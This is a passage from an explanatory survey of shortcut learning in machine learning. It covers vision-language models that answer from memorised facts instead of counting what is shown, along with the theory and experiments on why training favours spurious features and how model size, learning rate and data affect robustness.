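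*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses a few labelled examples of each concept as prototypes, and the model assigns concepts to an input by how similar it is to them. The paper reports large improvements in learning the right concepts with very few labels, including on real street scenes. The method depends on examples of the same concept clustering together in the network's internal representation. According to the 2026 overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels have eliminated all the shortcuts in the street scenes.

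### Making a model aware of the ambiguity

When developers cannot remove every shortcut, they can try to make the model uncertain about concepts that the labels don't determine. The bears method trains several concept extractors and encourages them to satisfy the rule in different ways. One might label pedestrians as red lights, while another labels red lights as pedestrians. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence in these two concepts and high confidence in concepts that the extractors identify consistently, such as "green light". In practice, 5 to 10 extractors are enough, but training them takes more computation than training one.

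A single extractor often cannot express this kind of uncertainty, because many systems treat the concepts in an image as independent. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian, and the model should assign 50% to "pedestrian only" and 50% to "red light only". If it treats the two concepts as independent and gives each a probability of 50%, it assigns 25% to each of those possibilities, 25% to "both" and 25% to "clear road". It therefore gives a 25% probability to driving on, even though both of the original possibilities meant "stop". *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) notes that this assumption makes it harder for models to detect their own reasoning shortcuts.

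A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single diffusion model to avoid the problem. It fills in the concepts step by step, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues report that it does at least as well as bears at recognising concepts out of distribution and at matching its confidence to its accuracy. Neither method gives the model the correct meanings, but people can use both to choose which concepts to label. In tests with bears, requesting labels where the model was least certain corrected the concepts with fewer labels than standard methods needed.

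## When does a pretrained model's knowledge override what it is shown?

Models also learn true facts during pretraining. These facts act as a prior, an expectation about the answer that precedes the input. Chickens have two legs, so a model that recognises a chicken and answers "two" without counting will be right about nearly every photograph, but wrong about one edited to add a third leg.

Relying on the prior can be the best policy for ordinary pictures even if the model can count. Suppose that 1 chicken picture in 10,000 shows three legs, the rest show two, and the model mistakes two legs for three or three for two 1% of the time when it counts. Always answering "two" is wrong 0.01% of the time, compared with 1% for counting. On a test where half the pictures show three legs, always answering "two" is wrong 50% of the time, while counting is still wrong only 1% of the time.

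More generally, let p be the share of pictures with three legs and e the error rate of counting. A count of three is more likely to be right than wrong when

p(1 − e) > e(1 − p),

which simplifies to p > e. Counting beats the prior only when unusual animals are more common than miscounts. The hospital's disease rate worked the same way in the X-ray example, where it decided the answer unless the evidence in the scan was strong.

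### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models from early 2025 that take both pictures and text (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini). They made small changes to pictures of familiar things, producing what researchers call counterfactual images, and asked the models neutral questions about them, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

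All five models scored 100% on the unmodified pictures. On the counterfactual test they averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar fact.

| Subject | Example of a change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | A dog has a fifth leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards | A Sudoku grid has an extra row | 2.3% |
| Logos | The Adidas logo has a fourth stripe | 6.1% |
| Flags | A flag has one star too few | 9.3% |
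| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern around it | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces | One piece is missing at the start | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | Two circles that usually match differ in size | 50.9% |

The illusions raise the overall average because their questions were yes-or-no and half the pictures were the original illusions. The models answered correctly for 78% of the originals and 24% of the altered versions. The average for the other six subjects is 11.4%. The patterned grids also differ from the rest because Vo and colleagues invented the patterns, so the expected answer came from the surrounding cells, not from pretraining.

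The models' perfect score on unmodified pictures shows that they knew the relevant facts, but not that they could count, because recalling a fact gives the same answer as counting.

### Prior knowledge or poor counting?

Several further tests help to separate the two explanations. The table shows the average accuracy of the same five models after each change.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17.1% |
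| Background removed | 38.1% |
| Name of the subject written above the picture | 12.6% |
| Instruction to answer only from what is visible | 18.9% |
| Request to double-check the answer | 19.8% |

Removing the background made the subject harder to recognise, and the share of answers that matched the familiar fact fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Accuracy rose by only about half as much, so many of the new answers were also wrong. Removing the background may also have made the parts easier to find. Adding a name such as "Adidas" is a cleaner test because it leaves the logo unchanged. It lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, which suggests that models rely more on what they have memorised when cues to the subject's identity are stronger.

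For models that reason in writing before they answer, accuracy on some of the questions rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. Answers that matched the familiar fact kept getting rarer as the reasoning lengthened. The models set the length of their own reasoning, and harder pictures may have led to longer reasoning, so this does not prove that the extra reasoning caused the decline in accuracy.

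Vo and colleagues also gave two models a pair of labelled examples, one of them a five-legged animal, and a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy on animals rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. For o4-mini, the share of answers giving the usual number of legs fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. Prior knowledge therefore cannot fully explain o4-mini's errors, since the model still miscounted after it had largely stopped giving the usual number.

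Vo and colleagues studied a smaller model, LLaVA-OneVision, by training a simple classifier on the output of its image encoder, the part that processes images. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time, while the whole model was right 50% of the time and almost always answered "four". The encoder's output seems to have contained information about the fifth leg that the whole model didn't use. However, the images of five-legged animals had gone through an extra round of editing, and the classifier may have relied on traces of it, which image encoders often pick up. The whole model also scored only 66% when distinguishing four plain rectangles from five, a task where no familiar fact could mislead it.

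### Do newer models still do this?

GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues added later, scored 30.7% on their test. It did well on chess pieces (84.7%) but not on animals (4.8%).

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that makes poor counting a less likely explanation. The test has mostly small numbers and 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair shows the same subject with its usual number of parts and with a different number, such as a rabbit with two ears and with four. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and recent Qwen and Gemma models, answered questions with four possible answers each.

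| | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The human scores come from the majority vote of 25 people on each picture, so a typical individual would probably score somewhat lower. The models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors on altered pictures, compared with about a third if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Average accuracy was similar (46.8%) when the models had to supply the number themselves.

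Calling a parrot "the animal" in the question made almost no difference, so recognising the parrot in the picture must be enough to bring up the familiar number. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did warning that some pictures were altered. Increasing internal attention to the relevant parts raised accuracy by 3.3 points in the 14 models with public weights. These gains support the idea that models underuse evidence they already have, but are small compared with the 48-point gap between models and people.

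The two studies found different effects of model size. Vo and colleagues found that larger open models gave the familiar answer more often than smaller ones, whereas Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models did better on altered pictures in every model family except Gemma 3. Vo and colleagues' 2025 comparison covered only two pairs of models, so it is weak evidence that more knowledge generally means more bias.

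Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off for their main results. Turning it on in four of the open models raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 points. They did not test the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, so it is uncertain how often those models give the familiar answer when reasoning is on.

Broader tests show that models still get some easy visual questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are simple for people. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 21 visual abilities, eight models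 all failed the same 16% of the questions in three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranked first outright in 11 of the abilities. Neither test pairs ordinary pictures with altered ones, so they cannot show how many errors come from prior knowledge.

The best current models therefore answer most simple visual questions correctly, though less reliably than their single-try scores indicate. The override was still large in several 2026 models when they answered without reasoning.

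### Familiar puzzles with one condition changed

The same problem can occur in text. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three closed doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three. Now suppose the doors are glass and the contestant has picked the one with the car. Switching always loses, but a model that recognises the puzzle and recalls its famous answer will still recommend switching.

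SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions, including trick questions and questions about space, time and social situations. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The benchmark's makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model.

This suggests that wording tricks are now a much smaller problem for the best models than they used to be. Kelly and colleagues' finding that extra reasoning helps more on text than on pictures also suggests this. But researchers cannot tell from an overall score on mixed questions how often a memorised solution overrides a changed condition. They would need to compare each familiar puzzle with its altered version, as Alzahrani and colleagues did with pictures.

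### Training on misleading pictures

If a model relies too much on familiar associations, developers could train it on cases where those associations mislead. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training helps with associations absent from the new training data.

The researchers began with 11,225 picture questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers selected errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature, such as an open umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. For each remaining case, the researchers generated ten pictures with the feature and ten without it, and kept the case if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower when the feature was present. This left 124 different associations.

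All 15 models tested scored 37.9% or lower on the original photos, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The researchers had chosen questions with a tempting wrong answer, which makes the low scores less surprising. Asking models to look out for misleading features helped, but the best result was only 51.6%.

Yang and colleagues then trained two smaller models further on different sets of pictures and tested them on associations they had left out of this training.

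| Further training on | Llama 3.2, new misleading photos | Llama 3.2, ordinary questions | Qwen 2.5, new misleading photos | Qwen 2.5, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original misleading photos | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |
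| Ordinary questions only | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |

Training on the generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on new misleading photos, so the models had learned something more general than a list of exceptions. It also lowered their accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Mixing ordinary questions into the training recovered about half of that loss but reduced the gain on misleading photos. Each test used only about 25 misleading photos, so a single photo changes accuracy by about four points.

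Yang and colleagues conclude that models may depend on shortcuts for their ordinary performance. We should expect this trade-off if the associations are usually right, as an open umbrella is a good sign of rain. Another possible explanation is that the models learned to avoid the answer suggested by the most noticeable feature, because that answer was always wrong in the generated training pictures. This rule would also do well on new misleading photos and badly on ordinary ones, even if the models did not examine the rest of the scene more carefully.

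### How pretraining sets the strength of the prior

When Vo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 labelled examples, they were using in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input without further training. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) analyses how the mix of tasks in pretraining affects this ability.

In their model, each task has a parameter θ, such as the slope of a line, and π(θ) is how common that task is in pretraining. The learner receives T examples of a task θ\* and has to work out which task it is. If the learner combines its prior with the examples in the best possible way, its expected error in identifying the task is at most

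((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) · log(1/π(θ\*))/T,

plus a term of order (log T)/T. Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that belongs to the measure of error. The rarer the task was in pretraining, the more examples the learner may need.

The logarithm appears because each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds. Suppose the prior odds against a third leg are 10,000 to 1 and each independent look at the picture favours three legs by a factor of 10. Four looks bring the odds to even. If the prior odds were 100 to 1, two looks would bring them to even.

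A heavy-tailed distribution gives more probability to tasks far from the average. For a task ten standard deviations away, log(1/π(θ\*)) is about 51 if π is a normal distribution and about 10 if π is a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. Under the t distribution, the main term of the bound therefore shrinks to a given size with about a fifth as many examples.

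Heavy tails also have drawbacks. Probabilities must add up to 1, so giving more to remote tasks leaves less for many of the tasks nearer the average. The model must also generalise from a limited number of pretraining tasks, N, to the full range. Azizian and Hasan's upper bound on the resulting error shrinks roughly as 1/√N, but heavier tails make large errors more likely, so the model needs more pretraining tasks to be reliable.

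They tested these predictions by training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on numerical problems. In one experiment, the model had to infer a linear relationship from up to 64 examples. With unlimited pretraining tasks, the normal distribution gave the lowest error when the test tasks were close to the pretraining average, and heavier-tailed distributions did better when they were far from it. With few pretraining tasks, the heavier-tailed distributions lost that advantage.

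This suggests that including more unusual cases in a language model's pretraining could make it easier for examples to override a familiar fact, but somewhat reduce accuracy on ordinary cases. However, Azizian and Hasan did not test language models, and their result on identifying tasks assumes that the learner weighs its prior and the evidence correctly. Vo and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption. Without the hint, the two labelled examples raised o4-mini's accuracy on animals only from 0.2% to 1.8%, and its written reasoning sometimes included doubts about whether the labels were right.

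### When the prior is the better guide

Counting is less reliable when a picture is blurred, so the prior should carry more weight. If 1 chicken in 10,000 has three legs and a photo is so blurred that counting would be wrong 30% of the time, a count of three is much more likely to be a mistake than a real third leg. With a photo sharp enough that a careful observer would miscount only one time in a million, a count of three is probably right. The condition p > e applies to each picture separately, because e depends on how clear the picture is.

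The errors in CounterCount are therefore hard to defend as sensible caution. The pictures were clear enough that people answered almost perfectly after a few seconds. A model that sees the parts less clearly would be more justified in falling back on the usual number, but the attention experiment suggests that the models had some of the evidence and gave it too little weight.

Models gave the usual number more often for pictures with parts removed (64–67%) than for pictures with parts added (22–36%). Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook. Another possible reason is that when a dog in an ordinary photo has three visible legs, the fourth is usually hidden behind the others, so "four" is the right answer to how many legs the dog has, though not to how many are visible.

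The right prior also depends on where people will use the model. Assuming that every car has four wheels does little harm in a model that sorts holiday photos, but it would make a model useless for checking toy cars for missing wheels. Priors elicited from language models for predictions from tabular data carry the same risk if the new setting differs from the one the model's knowledge describes.

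## Why does training favour the spurious feature?

When the core feature is noisy, a spurious feature can add information about the label, so using it can improve predictions on data like the training data. This doesn't explain why networks also use spurious features when the core feature predicts every label. For example, networks trained on Waterbirds rely on the background even though a bird's shape is enough to tell a waterbird from a landbird.

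Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this harder case in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, using tasks they designed to be easy. The core features predict the label perfectly and have the same distribution in every environment. The spurious feature is a separate input that takes only two values in training, such as grass or sand behind an animal, and is independent of the core features within each class.

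Linear classifiers failed even when the core features were enough to separate the classes. In one such task, a classifier had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and an extra input imitated a background colour. The more closely the colour matched the label in training, the less accurate the classifier was when the researchers reversed the match in testing.

### Hard examples and the size of the weights

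A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and uses the score's sign as its answer. A maximum-margin classifier places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training example. This is the same as finding the weights with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) that give every training example a score at least 1 away from zero on the correct side.

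Suppose the core feature is 2 for most cows and −2 for most camels, but 1 animal in 100 is hard to recognise and has a value of only 0.5 or −0.5. The background is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The training data have 1,000 animals on their usual background and 20 on the other one. About 10 of the 1,000 will be hard to recognise, but there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 will be. In that case, the two options are:

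| | Core only | Maximum margin |
|---|---|---|
| Core weight | 2 | 0.8 |
| Background weight | 0 | 0.6 |
| Norm | 2 | 1 |
| Score, hard cow on grass | 1 | 1 |
| Score, ordinary cow on sand | 4 | 1 |
| Score, hard cow on sand (not in training) | 1 | −0.2 |

Using the background halves the norm because it helps classify the hard animals, nearly all of which stand on their usual background. The classifier gets every training example right but mistakes a hard cow on sand for a camel.

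Nagarajan and colleagues call this cause a geometric skew. Let r be the norm needed to classify only the animals on unusual backgrounds, divided by the norm needed to classify all the animals, using core features alone in both cases. If the spurious feature is 1 or −1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier, w, satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

In the example, r is 0.5/2 = 0.25, which allows any weight from 0 to 3. If r is 0.01, the weight must be at least 0.8, and if r is 0.9, it can be at most 0.11. On real images, the researchers found that the norm grows with the number of examples, so r is small when few examples conflict with the spurious feature. They suspect that larger datasets contain more hard examples, but they don't prove it. (A minimum-norm regression example by Khani and Liang also shows reliance on an unnecessary feature, but there the spurious feature depends on the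 core one.)

### Slow correction by gradient descent

If there are no hard animals and the core feature is always 1 or −1, the maximum-margin classifier gives the background a weight of zero. Training can still produce a classifier that uses the background. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, and it approaches the maximum-margin solution extremely slowly.

Suppose that 90% of animals stand on their usual background and both weights start at zero. The first training step increases the background weight by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times as much as the core weight. The table shows how the weights change under the exponential loss, which is e raised to minus the score for the correct label. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

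| Training time | Core weight | Background weight | Background ÷ core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The background weight never goes back down. Its relative influence falls only because the core weight keeps growing, and that growth slows as the errors shrink. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. They prove that, on easy tasks without a geometric skew, the ratio of the two features' contributions is at most a constant times

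ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln t,

where p is the share of examples that match the spurious correlation and t is the training time. The bound is zero when p is one half.

In this example, the classifier still labels a cow on sand correctly at every stage. After a training time of 10,000, it would mislabel the cow only if the background value became about eight times as large. Slow correction therefore leaves a model vulnerable, but the harm depends on the shift.

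To isolate this cause in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of every training image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a spurious feature that conflicted with it. They then duplicated the matching copies until there were ten for every conflicting copy. Duplicates add no new hard examples, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the spurious feature, on both digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes.

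The evidence for the geometric cause in neural networks is less direct. In one experiment, researchers added a line to CIFAR-10 photos, and its colour predicted the class only in training. A network's accuracy fell by at least 10 points in testing, which the researchers attribute to the larger norms that networks need to fit more photos. They prove that linear classifiers ignore the spurious feature on easy tasks when neither skew is present, but they expect further causes in more complicated tasks.

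### Simple features first

On those easy tasks, a straight boundary is enough to use the core feature, but in real images shape is usually more complicated than colour. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature. The boundary needs one piece if all positive values have one label and all negative values the other, and four if the labels alternate in five bands.

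In one test, every image had a handwritten digit above a photo of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to classify it. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling the vehicles made essentially no difference, so the networks had ignored them.

This simplicity bias can also lower in-distribution accuracy. In some artificial datasets, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%, and the networks still relied only on the simple one. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the extreme bias in their artificial datasets is widespread in real ones. Shortcuts usually improve in-distribution accuracy while lowering out-of-distribution accuracy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that such a trade-off exists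 in regression, where relying on a spurious feature can reduce the in-distribution test loss.

A network may never learn the harder feature, partly because the easier one removes most of the errors the network would learn from. With the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, each example's influence on training is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the network gives the correct label. With two labels, this is about 0.5 at the start of training. Once an easy feature raises the probability to 99%, it falls to 0.01, so the example has a fiftieth of its original influence on how the network learns every other feature.

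*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones and named this effect "gradient starvation". *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, assuming two classes and a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its weights.

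A network trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift made a straight boundary possible, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

Training sometimes favours the spurious feature only at first. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, a network trained on Colored-MNIST learned the colours quickly, and digit shapes became dominant only later. The paper also finds that randomness in the data can keep the shortcut dominant.

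### A proof that the shortcut comes first

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a case where the core feature predicts the label perfectly but requires combining two inputs. Each example has d inputs, each 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these two inputs predicts the label on its own. The third input is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a share λ of examples. The remaining inputs are random.

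The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative. It learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step uses a small batch of examples. Every batch is new, so the network cannot memorise its training data and the result does not depend on a shortage of hard examples.

The proof follows the weights through two main phases:

- The weights on the third input grow exponentially. Those on the XOR combination can also grow exponentially, but they start from a contribution roughly √d times smaller. With 10,000 inputs, that is a hundredth of the size.
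- The network becomes confident in the third input's answer, and the remaining error signal for XOR becomes exponentially small.

As d grows, accuracy at the end of training approaches 100% on examples where the third input matches the label and 0% on the others. This happens within a number of steps that would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut.

The theorem assumes suitable ranges for the network's width, batch size, step size and initial weights. Its most restrictive condition is that λ must shrink faster than 1/log d, which makes conflicting examples vanishingly rare as d grows. Simulations suggest that the network can learn XOR later if λ stays constant. In runs with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, several hidden units began to learn XOR at around step 500, while others kept the shortcut, so the network contained both rules.

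For a simplified network with a single hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the rate at which the XOR weights grow once the shortcut has levelled off:

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ).

This is 0.40 when 10% of examples conflict with the shortcut and 0.09 when 1% do, so XOR takes more than four times as long to overtake the shortcut in the second case.

### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

The speed at which a network learns a shortcut does not by itself explain why the shortcut still matters after training. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to address both the speed and the lasting influence. For any two examples, this kernel measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays nearly constant during training.

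The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of outputs across examples that the network learns independently of one another. Each pattern's eigenvalue determines how fast the network learns it. With a squared-error loss, the remaining error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ is proportional to e^(−ηλt), where η is the step size and t is the training time. (This λ is not the share of conflicting examples.) If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, then when the error in the first has fallen to 1% of its initial value, the error in the second is still at 63%.

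Lim and colleagues analyse a linear network trained on round, normally distributed clusters, where the clusters that match the shortcut contain far more examples than those that conflict with it. They prove that directions close to the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut faster.

They also calculate each direction's weight after training with a squared-error loss. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles, the size of the weight for cluster k is

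π_k m_k / (V + π_k m_k²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, m_k is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that one cluster has 90% of the examples, another has 10%, and both distances are 1. With a variance of 0.1, the weights are 0.90 and 0.50. With a variance of 0.001, they are almost equal, at 0.999 and 0.990. The larger cluster's lasting influence therefore depends on how spread out the examples are.

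This result concerns the best linear function for the data, so it does not require an extremely wide network. It also does not depend on maximising a margin. Penalising large outputs, which *Gradient Starvation* proposes as a remedy, leaves the boundary unchanged under squared-error loss. Lim and colleagues conclude that the preference for large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning.

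They then tested a pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and on CelebA hair colour, where gender is the spurious feature. In both cases, the shortcut labels aligned better with the kernel's leading eigenfunctions than the true labels did. But the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels based on the network's predictions, which makes the agreement less surprising. Under their theory, a large cluster near zero can also have a small eigenvalue and still strongly affect the boundary, so learning speed is an imperfect predictor of final influence.

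### Features that predict nothing

*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) disputes the idea that spurious correlations are the main reason networks fail after a distribution shift. It proves that a network can learn background features that are uncorrelated with the label.

Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and learns by SGD from two equally common classes. The core features predict the label perfectly, and the background features are independent of it. During training, many hidden units come to respond mainly to one class each. Suppose a unit is active for every cow and for 10% of camels, and the background's average brightness is 0.5 for both. Since each class makes up half the data, the cows push the unit's brightness weight up by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the camels push it down by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. The net push is upwards, although brightness is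 independent of the animal. In a linear network, every unit responds to both classes, so the two pushes cancel out.

The in-distribution error approaches zero because the core features still separate the classes. After a shift that makes the background values negative, they cancel part of the core signal inside each unit, and the error stays large. An irrelevant variable also did harm in the earlier regression example, but through estimation error, which more data would reduce. Here the average push is not zero, so more data of the same kind would not remove it. However, the theorem assumes a severe shift, since the background values are never negative in training.

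Zhang and colleagues trained new networks on real images to copy the internal representations of pretrained models such as CLIP. The copies did about as well as the originals in-distribution, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals. They did even worse on photos from wildlife cameras and on a collection of images in different styles.

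Spurious correlations could still explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues argue that they cannot, because a copy should inherit the same correlations as its original. But the copies learned only from in-distribution images, where they could have used new shortcuts to reproduce the original's output. A cleaner test added red pixels, unrelated to the label, around CIFAR-10 photos, and the network's learned features then showed clear differences in colour.

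An experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues shows that the two explanations can be hard to tell apart. They tinted most photos of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, independently of the label, and then tested a network on green photos only. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points. Feature contamination could explain the drop, but they instead found a hidden correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels.

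### Do larger models rely on shortcuts more?

A larger network has more capacity to learn a complicated core feature, but also to memorise the examples that a shortcut gets wrong. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size while giving small groups extra weight in the training loss.

| Task | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, large models |
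|---|---|---|
| CelebA hair colour | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | At least 42.4% |

The large models had zero training error and lower average test error. A small model cannot memorise the heavily weighted exceptions, so it has to use a feature that works for them too. A large model can use the shortcut for most examples and memorise the rest, much as the maximum-margin classifier used the background for the hard animals. In simulated data, increasing model size did no harm when the groups were equally common or the researchers removed the spurious feature.

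Ordinary training, which doesn't use the extra weights, gives a different result. Sagawa and colleagues found that it left worst-group error high at every model size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that under ordinary training, larger models never did worse on the worst group, and that larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and on a language task. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) also reports that larger pretrained models generally helped, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes in training.

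The largest comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), tested 194 models that match images with text, without training them further. On CelebA, the models had to identify hair colour despite its link with gender. On UrbanCars, they had to classify cars as urban or country types despite two misleading cues, the background and a nearby object such as a cow. The last row compares models that differ only in size.

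| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change in a larger model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

On UrbanCars, the larger model did better in 12 of the matched comparisons and worse in 13. Data quality may matter more than model size. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to filtering alone, but the averages cover different model designs, which could explain part of it.

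### Larger training steps

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects how much a network relies on shortcuts. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained several types of network at different rates, in most cases until the networks classified every training example correctly. On artificial and partly artificial datasets, higher rates gave better accuracy on test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. They also improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds for a larger pretrained network.

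Barsbey and colleagues begin their explanation when a network has learned the shortcut but not the core feature. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident, even when it is wrong. Suppose that 10% of examples conflict with the shortcut. If the network favours the shortcut's answer with a score of 1, the cross-entropy loss is 0.31 on each matching example and 1.31 on each conflicting one, and the conflicting examples account for 32% of the total loss. With a score of 5, the losses are 0.007 and 5.007, and the conflicting examples' share rises to 99%. The next steps therefore mostly correct the shortcut's mistakes.

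This is compatible with gradient starvation, which weakens the signal from examples that the shortcut predicts correctly. Examples that conflict with the shortcut still provide a strong signal if there are enough of them and the network does not memorise them. Barsbey and colleagues argue that a low learning rate weakens the pressure to drop the shortcut, so a network can keep it and memorise the exceptions.

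Across Barsbey and colleagues' datasets, accuracy on data without the spurious correlation was strongly related to the peak share of the loss that came from conflicting examples during training. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, and they say a complete account is still missing. Raising the learning rate helps only up to a point, because training becomes unstable if the steps are too large. Within that limit, it worked as well as or better than changing the batch size, penalising large weights or using a loss designed to emphasise difficult examples.

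## Does better in-distribution accuracy predict better accuracy after a shift?

Developers can easily measure ID accuracy but often have no data from the places where people will use a model. If the models with the best ID accuracy were also the most accurate after a shift, developers could choose those models, and shortcuts would matter little in practice.

### Accuracy on the line

Good evidence links higher ID accuracy to higher OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

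| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | New photos collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photos | Test photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet photos | New photos collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite photos, 2002–2013 | Satellite photos, 2016–2018 (worst region) | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, pretrained models | Photos from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
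| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Photos from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually lost accuracy after the shift, but their ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, using more training data or training for longer moved a model along the same line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy after the shift.

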